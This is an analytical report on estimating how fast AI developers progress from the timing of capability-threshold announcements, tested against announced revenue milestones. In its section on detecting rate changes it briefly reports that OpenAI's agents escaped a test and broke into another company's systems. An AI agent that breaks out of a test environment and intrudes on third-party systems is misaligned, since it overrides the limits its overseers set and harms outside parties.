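# What the Timing of AI Capability-Threshold Announcements Reveals About the Speed of Progress

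## What an announcement date reveals beyond the announcement

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish descriptions of the levels of ability they would consider dangerous, called *capability thresholds*, and promise to take precautions when a model reaches them. When a model crosses a threshold, or might have, the company may say so publicly, often in a sentence or two. Once a company has announced two or three crossings, outsiders can use the time between announcements to estimate how fast it is progressing, which the company may not have meant to reveal.

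A government that runs its own AI programme and reports to treaty partners would be in the same position, so *developer* means any company or state that makes these announcements. An *observer* is anyone who reads them, such as a rival, treaty partner, regulator or analyst.

### Thresholds and coarse disclosures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI). In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases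 a High model. For a Critical model, it also promises them during development, whether or not it plans a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such promises "if-then commitments".

A *coarse disclosure* states only which side of a threshold a capability is on. If a developer rates a model High, for example, observers learn only that its capability is somewhere between the High and Critical thresholds, which can be far apart. Coarse disclosures can be even vaguer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers announced only that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

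### The crossing date and the announcement date

The clearest recent case is OpenAI's Astra model. On August 7, 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1 that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, and released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

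None of the three is necessarily the *crossing date*, the day the capability passed the threshold. A test can only show that the crossing has already happened. OpenAI reached its August judgement the night before it published, based on evaluations from the preceding few days. But according to the company's account of its computing use in *Research acceleration* (2026), it was already running training experiments on Astra-class models between July 20 and August 6, so the capability may have existed before anyone tested for it.

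The *reporting lag* is the time between the crossing date and the *announcement date*. In the Astra case, the part OpenAI plainly controlled, from judgement to first publication, lasted less than a day. Outsiders don't know how long the part from crossing to judgement lasted, and quite possibly OpenAI doesn't either.

Economists who study disclosure make a similar distinction. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) models a sender who finds evidence on one date and chooses when to show it. If the evidence carries a *timestamp*, a verifiable date of origin, the audience can tell how old it is. Audit reports and medical test results often have one. An old news photograph reused for a new story usually doesn't, nor does a sale that a salesperson held back until the next quarter. OpenAI's remark that it had concluded "last night" is an informal timestamp, but it dates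 the judgement rather than the crossing, and nobody outside the company could verify it.

### Two developers with the same news

Suppose two developers announce on the same day, in identical wording, that they have crossed threshold 3. The first announced threshold 2 six months ago, and the second announced it two years ago.

Converting these dates into speeds requires three assumptions: both developers mean the same thing by thresholds 2 and 3, both announce promptly, and threshold 3 lies two doublings of capability above threshold 2 on whatever scale they use. Under these assumptions, the first developer has been doubling its capability every three months and the second every twelve. If both keep their pace for another year, the first will have multiplied its capability by sixteen and the second by two. An observer who read only the threshold 3 announcements would rank the two as equals,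 because the difference comes entirely from the dates of their threshold 2 announcements, which are public.

The first assumption is weakest in comparisons between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the companies' thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified, so "threshold 3" may be much harder to reach at one developer than at another. Comparing a developer with its own past avoids that problem, but the result still depends on the *threshold spacing*, meaning how much capability lies between one threshold and the next. In cyber, for example, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026, as it later noted, then reported a possible Critical model in August and a confirmed one in September. The interval is between five and seven months, depending on which dates one picks. That is close to the interval of the fast developer above, but nobody has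 said how many doublings separate High from Critical. The dates alone give only months per threshold, so an observer who wants a doubling time has to get the spacing from another source.

The later calculations use a made-up record called the *five-threshold example*. In it, the fast developer has five thresholds instead of two, still two doublings apart, and its pace of one doubling every three months holds only on average.

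### Four things an observer may want

An observer who asks how far along a developer is may mean any of four things, and the dates serve them unequally.

A developer's current capability level is the easiest thing to infer from its announcements. The latest announcement sets a minimum, and the absence of a further one suggests a maximum. Both developers in the toy case are past threshold 3 and, as far as anyone knows, short of threshold 4. That is enough for a regulator who only needs to check whether certain safeguards are due. But if the paces hold, this information will be out of date in six months for the fast developer and in two years for the slow one.

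The average *rate of progress*, capability gained per unit of time, takes two dates and a spacing.

Detecting a change in that rate takes at least three dates. Suppose the fast developer had needed eighteen months to get from threshold 1 to threshold 2, and then six to get from 2 to 3. Its average would be one threshold every twelve months, which describes neither interval. If the thresholds are equally spaced, its speed tripled. But threshold 3 may simply have been closer to threshold 2 than threshold 2 was to threshold 1, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which. Slowdowns that begin and end between two announcements are even harder to detect. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks after its agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An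 observer with only the February and August dates could not have found that pause, which the public knows about because OpenAI wrote about it.

The fourth quantity is the likely date of the next crossing, which people often plan around. Defenders want to know how long they have to patch, and rivals want to know how long they have to catch up. The forecast combines the level with the rate and assumes the rate will last, so errors in either affect it. Some developers may supply such a forecast themselves. The evaluation group METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, has the developer define at least one risk tier beyond its models' present abilities and estimate when its models may reach it. If a developer doesn't publish its estimate, observers have to make their own from the announcement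 dates.

The distinction between level and speed sometimes blurs, because some thresholds are themselves speeds. One of the two tests for Critical self-improvement in OpenAI's framework is that a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic worded its own threshold for AI research as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities grow or the productivity of researchers, and the company clarified the definition in version 3.1 of its policy. A developer that announces crossing such a threshold discloses its speed of progress, whatever date it chooses for the announcement.

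### How dates and silence change beliefs

An observer usually has some beliefs already, and *Bayesian updating* is the standard account of how to revise them. The observer gives each hypothesis a starting probability, estimates how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the evidence more likely. That evidence can be an announcement or another month without one.

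Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a developer is fast, crossing a threshold every six months on average, or slow, crossing one every two years. Assume also that the daily chance of a crossing stays constant until one happens, and that the developer announces it at once. (The numbers are invented, as in the toy case.) If the announcement comes after exactly six months, the probability that the developer is fast rises only modestly, from 50 to about 65 percent, because slow developers sometimes cross a threshold that quickly too. If a full year passes with no announcement, the probability falls to about 18 percent, so the observer can learn a good deal about a developer's speed even when it publishes nothing.

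Silence is weaker evidence when the developer might be hiding a crossing. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that the developer would keep its next crossing secret for the whole year, the same twelve months of silence lower the probability only to about 41 percent.

When everyone knows that a sender holds evidence, the sender may be unable to hide it by staying silent. The sender with the best evidence shows it, the sender with the next best then has reason to do the same, and so on, until only the sender with the worst evidence is silent. Kolb and Zhou trace this line of work to papers from 1980 and 1981. Papers from 1985 and 1988 showed that senders with bad news can still hide among those with no evidence if the audience is unsure whether a sender has any. AI developers are well placed to do this, because a developer's silence about threshold 4 may mean that the model has not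 crossed it, that nobody has tested the model, or that the developer has decided to wait.

In Kolb and Zhou's model, the pressure of silence ends with disclosure because the sender only ever gets one piece of evidence. With a series of thresholds, the pressure continues until the sender announces the last one. After the sender announces threshold 3, the observer starts waiting for threshold 4 and keeps updating.

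Audiences can also draw inferences from a date that is itself unrelated to the quality of the news. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a manager who may learn several facts about a firm over time and chooses when to tell investors. When the manager learns a fact is independent of the firm's value, yet in equilibrium investors interpret later disclosures more favourably because they consider why the manager disclosed at that time. Threshold dates give an observer more information, even before considering the developer's motives, because the time it takes to get from one threshold to the next depends directly on the developer's speed.

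### Why a developer might share its level and guard its speed

Developers announce a model's capability level to explain why they are adding new safeguards, to keep a promise, and to give outsiders a chance to prepare. OpenAI said it was sharing the August news about Astra because the public and the security community should know of a possible shift in capabilities. None of these purposes obviously requires disclosing a doubling time, which would be very useful to a competitor deciding how much to spend next quarter.

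Even a single warning can reveal more than the sender intends. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory whose warning certifies only a hazard. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival also reads the warning as a sign of progress and may speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead that a rival could still contest lose the most from this, and in the model they stay silent more often. The modeled laboratory issues at most one warning, but a dated series of warnings would also show the rival how fast the laboratory is progressing.

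The developer would like to keep its speed private, but others want it known. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask policymakers to consider requiring standardized reports on, among other things, the pace of AI progress inside companies. They worry that AI systems that do AI research could compress years of advances into months, and that developers use such systems internally first, where outsiders cannot see them. By one set of estimates, which they call uncertain, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else slowed it. A developer that once needed six months to reach each threshold would then need about eighteen days, and a statement of its capability level could be out of date before a ministry had finished discussing it.

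Some of the pressure comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the policy institute IFP. Pacing that research requires some measure of how fast it is moving. OpenAI argues that companies, including itself, should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, but in the same document it also says security and proprietary information need to be protected. A company can hold both positions, and where it draws the line between disclosure and protection is a practical question.

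Answering this question takes four steps. The first is to estimate the speed of progress from the dates and check the method on a record whose true values are public. The second is to correct that estimate, because AI companies hedge, test late and declare thresholds in ways that distort it. The third is to decide who should see the result, and to allow for developers that hold back because they know what observers will do with it. The fourth is to choose a timing rule, which could be a delay, a free choice of date, batches on a fixed schedule or a limit on the whole series. This comes last because how much the rule should hide depends on who is reading.

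## Estimating speed from the dates of crossings

Doctors and engineers often face the same problem as someone reading capability announcements. They know the day a patient fell ill or a machine part failed, but they couldn't watch the gradual decline before it. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2007) reviews statistical models for this situation. The models treat the patient's health or the part's strength as a hidden quantity that changes over time, and the illness or failure as the moment when it first reaches a threshold. For AI, the hidden quantity is capability, which rises instead of falling.

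To use these models, an observer places the thresholds on a common scale, measures the time between announcements, makes an assumption about how capability changes between thresholds, and then calculates a rate and its likely error. Nobody appears to have applied the models to capability announcements, so the figures for the five-threshold example are this report's own calculations from published formulas.

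### Putting the thresholds on a common scale

Progress can be conveniently measured in *doublings* because AI capability has tended to grow by a roughly constant percentage per month, so the number of doublings rises in a roughly straight line over time. One candidate for the quantity that doubles is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person.

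Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show how to place very different tests on one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to give each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. A model's expected score depends on the difference between the two, and is 50 percent when they are equal. If a developer defined a threshold as a score of 50 percent on some test, the threshold's position on the scale would be that test's difficulty number.

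Scores on their scale also convert to time horizons, which double with each increase of about 0.19 units. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65, so about 5.6 doublings separate them. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, which gives a doubling time of about five months.

The speed estimate depends only on the distances between thresholds, so an error that puts every threshold too high by the same factor doesn't affect it. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A systematic error in those times could shift the models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

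However, the dates alone can't determine the distances between thresholds. If a developer's thresholds were four doublings apart instead of two, and its rate and random fluctuations were also twice as large, it would cross them on the same dates. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025) describes the usual solution in medicine, which is to set the size of the random movement to 1 and measure everything else against it. That works for comparing patients, but it doesn't give a doubling time. The example therefore assumes that the observer knows the spacing, which is often untrue for real AI thresholds.

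The top of the scale is the hardest part to calibrate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI models' research abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. Ho and colleagues also think their own method overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

### A steady trend with random movement

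Once the thresholds have positions, the observer subtracts each crossing date from the next, so five thresholds give four intervals. The observer can use the time before the first crossing only if they know where and when the developer started.

The simplest realistic model of what happens during an interval is *Brownian motion with drift*, a steady trend plus random movement. If capability is at zero at the start, then after t months it is

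X(t) = mt + sW(t)

Here m is the rate of progress in doublings per month, and W is standard Brownian motion, whose changes over separate periods are independent and normally distributed. The *volatility* s, in doublings per square-root month, sets the standard deviation of the random movement, which grows with the square root of time. With s = 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.3 doublings after one month and 0.6 after four.

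The random part represents events such as failed training runs, lucky discoveries and late chip deliveries. Because the shocks accumulate, a developer that falls behind its trend doesn't automatically catch up. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a model of this kind on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used only the data available at past dates to forecast later costs, then compared the errors with those the model predicted. The fit was good, and it improved when they allowed for some persistence in the shocks. On average, the random walk also gave more accurate forecasts than a fixed trend line with temporary deviations.

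In this model, the time needed to gain a distance d follows an *inverse Gaussian distribution*. The name is a little misleading. A Gaussian, or normal, distribution describes where the moving quantity is at a fixed time, and the inverse Gaussian describes when it first reaches a fixed level. *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026), which uses the distribution for particles drifting towards a receiver, gives its two parameters. They are the mean, d/m, and a shape parameter, d²/s². The variance of any inverse Gaussian is the cube of the mean divided by the shape, so here it is

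(d/m)³ ÷ (d²/s²) = ds²/m³

In the five-threshold example, d is 2 doublings, m is one third of a doubling per month and s is 0.3. The mean interval is then 6 months, the variance is 4.86 and the standard deviation is about 2.2 months. About 57 percent of intervals are shorter than the mean because a few long ones raise it.

### Why only the totals matter

To estimate m, the observer asks how probable the recorded intervals would be under each possible rate. Statisticians call this probability, viewed as a function of the rate, the *likelihood*. *Inverse Gaussian Distribution, Introduction and Applications* (2025) gives the density for a single interval of length t:

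f(t) = d / (s√(2πt³)) × exp[−(d − mt)² / (2s²t)]

Multiplying out the square splits the exponent into three terms:

−d²/(2s²t) + md/s² − m²t/(2s²)

The first term and the fraction in front of the exponential don't contain m, so they affect every candidate rate equally and cannot help the observer choose between rates. The other two terms depend on the interval only through its distance d and its length t.

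Capability is exactly at the threshold when it crosses, so each interval starts afresh from a known level and is independent of the others. The likelihood of the whole record is therefore the product of the separate densities, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If D is the total distance and T the total time, everything that depends on m collapses into

exp[(mD − m²T/2) / s²]

If the rate is constant and s is known, the observer can discard the individual dates and keep only the total distance D and the total time T. Statisticians call such a summary *sufficient*. The expression is largest at m = D/T, and the standard error of that estimate (the typical size of its error) is s/√T.

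Prompt crossing dates reveal the average rate exactly as well as a continuous feed of the developer's exact capability up to the last crossing would. *Bayesian sequential least-squares estimation for the drift of a Wiener process* (Ekström, Karatzas and Vaicenavicius, 2019) starts from a standard result for an observer who sees the entire path. If s is 1, the observer should multiply the prior probability of each rate u by exp(uy − u²t/2), where y is the level reached and t is the time elapsed. How the path got there makes no difference. The result holds at a crossing as well as at a fixed time, because the observer can see when the crossing happens. At the last crossing, y is D and t is T, which gives the same expression as the one from the dates.

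A continuous feed of capability measurements contains far more data than the dates of crossings, but the extra data is about random movement. Between any two thresholds, the ups and downs must add up to the distance between them, and only that total affects the estimate of average speed.

Economists face the same problem when they estimate trends in share prices. *Optimal Stopping and Utility in a Simple Model of Unemployment Insurance* (2019) points out that the usual estimate of the trend uses only the last observed value, so more frequent readings don't reduce its error. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) gives the same standard error, volatility divided by the square root of time, and notes that it can take decades to establish that a share price has a trend. The trend is much easier to estimate for a fast AI developer, because it is large compared with the random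 movement.

The condition that s is known matters because four intervals give only a rough estimate of it. A continuous feed would determine s almost perfectly, since frequent readings show the size of the small movements.

### The five-threshold example

Suppose the developer's four intervals add up to 24 months, as they will on average. The observer divides 8 doublings by 24 months and gets one third of a doubling a month. The standard error is 0.3/√24, or about 0.06, which is 18 percent of the estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 2.2 to 4.7 months.

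That is enough to tell a three-month doubling time from a six-month one. A six-month doubling time means a rate of one sixth of a doubling a month, which is 2.7 standard errors below the estimate. The record is about 41 times as probable under the faster rate as under the slower one. An observer who first thought the two rates equally likely would now give the faster one a probability of about 98 percent. After only one six-month interval, the ratio would have been 2.5 to 1 and the probability about 72 percent.

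After that, the estimate becomes more precise only slowly. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* gives a formula for how long a record must be to detect a trend, and the same reasoning works for the difference between two rates. By the usual standards (a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real difference), telling the two doubling times apart takes about 25 months. Reducing the error to 10 percent of the rate would take 81 months, or about 13 crossings that occur roughly on schedule. Few thresholds drafted today are likely to still be in use by then.

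The estimated rate is also slightly too high on average, because D/T rises more when chance shortens the record than it falls when chance lengthens the record by the same amount. The bias is about 3 percent over four intervals and 13 percent over one. The average number of months per doubling, T/D, doesn't have this bias, which is a reason to report a doubling time instead of a rate.

The observer expects the next crossing in another six months, give or take about two and a half. Farmer and Lafond split this kind of forecast error into two parts, one from future shocks and one from not knowing the true trend. Here future shocks account for four fifths of the variance, so even an observer who knew the developer's rate exactly would be off by about 2.2 months.

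All of this depends on the assumption that s is 0.3, which may be too low, judging by other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger random movements. The two curves they fitted to this relationship give an s of about 0.44 or 0.89 for a developer that doubles every three months. Neither figure is very reliable, because the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved less than a third as quickly as this developer. But if s is 0.44, a six-month doubling time is only 1.9 standard errors from the estimate, and if s is 0.89, it is less than one standard error away.

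The frontier scores of Ho and colleagues, however, rise in a roughly straight line, which is some evidence of fairly steady progress. But the scores follow the best model from any company, so one developer's bad quarter doesn't show up if a competitor has a good one.

Instead of assuming a value for s, an observer can estimate it from how uneven the intervals are. Four intervals give a poor estimate, so the confidence interval has to be wider. If the estimate were 0.3, the 95 percent interval for the doubling time would be 1.9 to 7.2 months instead of 2.2 to 4.7, and would no longer exclude six months.

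### What the dates don't show

Three hypothetical developers each take 24 months to complete four intervals. The first crosses a threshold every six months. The second takes three months for each of its first two intervals and nine for each of the last two, and the third takes nine months for each of its first two and three for each of the last two. Under a constant rate, the best estimate is one third of a doubling a month for all three, although the second seems to be slowing down and the third speeding up.

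The individual dates are still useful for checking whether the rate was constant. With s at 0.3, a constant rate would produce intervals as uneven as the second or third developer's only about one time in fifty, so an observer would have good reason to suspect a change. Smaller or more recent changes are much harder to detect, because a rate estimated from one six-month interval has an error of about 37 percent.

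Suppose the first three intervals took six months each and the fourth took three. The developer's measured speed has doubled, but the increase is only 1.8 times its standard error, below the usual cutoff of about two. If the underlying rate had not changed, about 4 percent of intervals would still be three months or shorter, and about 14 percent of four-interval records would contain at least one that short. If the fourth interval had taken four months instead, the measured speed would have risen by half, and the increase would be about as large as its standard error.

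A feed would show changes within the last six months, though it wouldn't improve the estimate for the period as a whole. If the developer made no progress for four months and then gained two doublings in the next two, the crossing dates would show an ordinary six-month interval. On a feed, the difference between the two periods would be almost four times its standard error. That is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because an observer who searches for a break will usually find one somewhere. Still, such changes may be what matters most to anyone worried about a sudden acceleration.

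Recent accelerations are difficult to measure even with much better data. Ho and colleagues simulated records of many models and benchmarks in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled. Under moderate noise, their method detected the change within two to three months when all the models accelerated. It also reported an acceleration in an average of 38 percent of simulated records without one.

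Inside access doesn't remove the problem either. METR saw internal benchmark and training data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster.

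### A year of silence

After the last crossing, a feed and a set of dates are no longer equivalent, because only the feed shows the current level. Someone with only the dates has to work out how surprising it is that the developer hasn't announced another crossing.

Suppose the developer in the example has a sixth threshold, again two doublings up, and twelve months pass without an announcement. *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the formula for where a moving quantity is likely to be if it hasn't yet reached its boundary. Adding up that density over every level below the threshold gives the probability of silence. With s at 0.3, the results are:

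| Doubling time | Average wait for the next threshold | Chance of no crossing in 6 months | Chance of no crossing in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 43% | 2% |
| 4 months | 8 months | 69% | 12% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 88% | 40% |
| 12 months | 24 months | 97% | 75% |

Six months without an announcement is weak evidence about the speed of progress, since even the fastest developer in the table has a 43 percent chance of going that long without one. A full year without one is about 24 times as probable under a six-month doubling time as under a three-month doubling time.

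After a silent year, the probability that the developer is fast is about 2 percent under the drift model, compared with 18 percent in the earlier example, which assumed a constant daily chance of a crossing. The results differ because a developer in the drift model has to cover the whole distance to the next threshold, which makes both very short and very long waits rarer.

But the observer in the five-threshold example already has evidence for the three-month doubling time, because the four intervals from two years of announcements favoured it over the six-month one by 41 to 1. The year of silence favours the six-month doubling time by 24 to 1, which leaves the three-month one ahead by only about 1.7 to 1, or a probability of 63 percent. If the observer considers every possible rate instead of just these two, the year of silence moves the best estimate of the doubling time from three months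 to a little under four.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the developer's current capability. If the doubling time is six months and the developer hasn't crossed the sixth threshold after a year, its capability is on average about one doubling above the fifth threshold, or halfway to the sixth.

These figures assume that the developer announced crossings promptly and progressed at a constant rate. A developer that was fast for two years and then stalled would produce the same silence, as would one that crossed the threshold in month seven and did not announce it. An observer who sees a year without announcements after four quick crossings should probably give those explanations more weight than the possibility that the developer was slow all along and got lucky four times.

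### What has to be true

The calculations above assume that the observer knows the spacing and s, and that the developer announces promptly. Delays and reporting schedules add further error.

The assumption of a constant rate fits recent history least well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit had separate lines for earlier models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and which improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that limited the number of attempts, showed no acceleration, so the speed-up may be concentrated in areas like programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

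When the rate varies, D/T is still a reasonable estimate of the average over the period. It's less safe to use that average in the other formulas as if the rate had been constant. *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* proves that estimates made this way can converge on the wrong value as data accumulates. A changing rate therefore affects forecasts and calculations from silence more than it affects the estimate of the average, because they rely on the whole distribution of crossing times.

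Brownian motion is also continuous, whereas AI progress comes partly in jumps. Epoch AI found a one-off leap when reasoning models appeared, in addition to the faster trend. A new model that lands one doubling above a threshold has only one more doubling to go before the next, so the following interval will look unusually short. A model could even cross two thresholds on the same day. Over a long record this mostly averages out, but someone looking only at the latest interval could easily mistake the effect of a jump for an acceleration.

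The shocks may not be independent either. Farmer and Lafond found good evidence that a year of unusually fast improvement in a technology tends to be followed by another. If that is also true of AI, a run of quick crossings contains less information than the same number of independent ones, and the true standard error is larger than s/√T.

An observer can't settle these doubts by studying the crossing dates more closely. *First-passage time of a Brownian motion* (2023) shows that other random processes produce exactly the same inverse Gaussian distribution, so even a long record of intervals that matched it perfectly wouldn't identify the process that produced them. Testing whether the method gives the right speed requires a case in which both the dates and the underlying quantity are public.

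## A test of the method on announced revenue milestones

Revenue announcements provide a way to test the method. Through 2025 and most of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their sales at irregular intervals, often saying only that they had passed some number of billions. Outsiders estimated growth from these figures, and one group published a forecast. Anthropic later had to file accounts because it applied to sell shares to the public, so anyone can now compare its announcements with its recorded revenue.

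The companies usually announce *annualized revenue*, or *run rate*, which is revenue over a recent period, such as a month, extrapolated to a year. The growth rates and interpolations below are this report's calculations unless a source is named.

### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of 74 AI company revenue records drawn from company statements and press reports. Each record has separate fields for the date the figure describes and the date the report appeared, which correspond to the crossing date and the announcement date. The database still contains mistakes. For example, the documentation's sample entry, for OpenAI's September 2026 revenue, has a publication date three weeks before the date the figure describes, probably because someone typed September instead of October.

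For the forecast, Epoch AI fitted a constant percentage growth rate to each company's annualized revenue, starting when the company first reported $1 billion. The fitted rates were about 10-fold a year for Anthropic (90 percent confidence interval 8 to 12) and about 3.4-fold for OpenAI (3.3 to 3.6). On those trends, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026 (90 percent interval February 2026 to April 2027), at roughly $43 billion. The forecast was public by February 20, 2026, when gu-log's *Epoch Data* (2026) discussed it.

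Epoch AI warned that the intervals covered only the statistical noise in the data, and that growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger. It also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had already slowed. A trend with a break in July 2025 fitted the data better, by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1, and implied growth of 7-fold a year since then. If that continued, the crossover would come in December 2026.

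A much cruder calculation gives almost the same answer as the main forecast. By February 12, 2026, an observer could know that Anthropic had gone from $1 billion to $14 billion since the start of 2025, and that OpenAI had gone from $5 billion to $20 billion during 2025. Extending those two average growth rates puts the crossover in late August 2026, at about $49 billion. If OpenAI instead started 2025 at $6 billion, as some reports said, the crossover moves to mid-July. The figures between each company's first and last hardly affect the result, as the random-walk formulas for crossing dates would suggest.

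### The milestones that followed

Anthropic's figures for the end of 2025 and for February, April and May 2026 come from its own announcements, which Willison (2026) collected. The two earlier figures are from Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*, and the July 2026 figure is from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's August review of the revenue data. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) takes the October figure from Anthropic's amended share prospectus and calculates the September one. Where a source gives only a month, the table uses an assumed date within that month.

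| Anthropic | Annualized revenue | Growth since previous figure, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | | |
| End of July 2025 | $5 billion | 16-fold | 3.0 months |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | 43-fold | 2.2 months |
| April 6, 2026 | $30 billion | 190-fold | 1.6 months |
| Mid-May 2026 | $47 billion | 67-fold | 2.0 months |
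| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
| September 30, 2026 | $71 billion | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| October 31, 2026 | $81 billion | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |

Growth rates over short intervals are very sensitive to the exact dates. In late May, Anthropic said it had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month". If that happened on May 1, the growth rate since April 6 was about 700-fold a year, but if it happened on May 28, the rate was about 23-fold.

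OpenAI's growth was slower and steadier. Its 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's data hub and Digital Watch's *Strong growth pushes OpenAI past $20 billion in annualised revenue*. The Information derived the March 2026 figure from OpenAI's statement that it was making $2 billion a month, and Sacra gives the July figure. The last two figures come from KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

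| OpenAI | Annualized revenue | Growth since previous figure, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $5 billion | | |
| Mid-August 2025 | $13 billion | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | 3.1-fold | 7.3 months |
| End of March 2026 | $24 billion | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| End of July 2026 | $40 billion | 4.6-fold | 5.4 months |
| End of September 2026 | almost $50 billion | 3.8-fold | 6.2 months |
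| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | none | |

### When Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Interpolating between the announcements suggests that Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's around March 20, 2026, at about $23 billion. The public learned of it on April 6, when Anthropic announced $30 billion. Recorded revenue is consistent with this estimate. OpenAI took in more than Anthropic in the first quarter ($5.7 billion to $4.7 billion) and less in the second ($6.7 billion to $11.6 billion).

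Epoch AI's main estimate was about five months late, and the version with the slowdown was about nine months late. The actual date fell inside the 90 percent interval, but that interval was fourteen months wide. Predicting a crossover wasn't especially bold either. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in December 2025 that a crossover was perhaps the most likely outcome within a year.

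The crossover date also depends on how the companies count revenue. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share (You and Bye). AlgeriaTech's *The Fastest Revenue Ramp in AI History* puts the difference at up to $8 billion a year in April, more than the gap between the two companies' revenues at the time. Reducing Anthropic's revenue by that proportion moves the crossover to late April.

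Adjusting OpenAI's figures instead has a much larger effect. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 29 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. About nine days later, it emerged that OpenAI had told investors the September figure was almost $50 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, traced the higher number to the company's investors, who Epoch AI explains had tried to add the revenue that cloud partners kept. Their estimate was therefore closer to Anthropic's way of counting, which put Anthropic's run rate at about $71 billion that month. If the investors were roughly right, the two companies were about level in September on comparable accounting, six months after Anthropic had apparently moved ahead.

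An observer who took the $70 billion at face value would also have overestimated OpenAI's growth rate. Measured from July, revenue would have appeared to grow 28-fold a year instead of 3.8-fold. Measured from the start of 2025, it would have appeared to grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold. The second overestimate is smaller because the same error is spread over 21 months instead of two.

### The average was predictable and the changes were not

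Anthropic's later revenue is a stricter test of the forecast. It grew from $14 billion on February 12 to $81 billion on October 31, an average rate of 11.6-fold a year, which is close to the 10-fold trend. The 10-fold trend would have given $73 billion by the end of October, and the 7-fold trend $56 billion. OpenAI fell short of its trend. At 3.4-fold a year from the end of 2025, its revenue would have reached about $61 billion by the end of November, but it reached $50 billion.

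According to investor reporting that Epoch AI cites, Anthropic was projecting growth of fourfold or less in 2026, but its run rate had already grown more than fivefold by mid-May.

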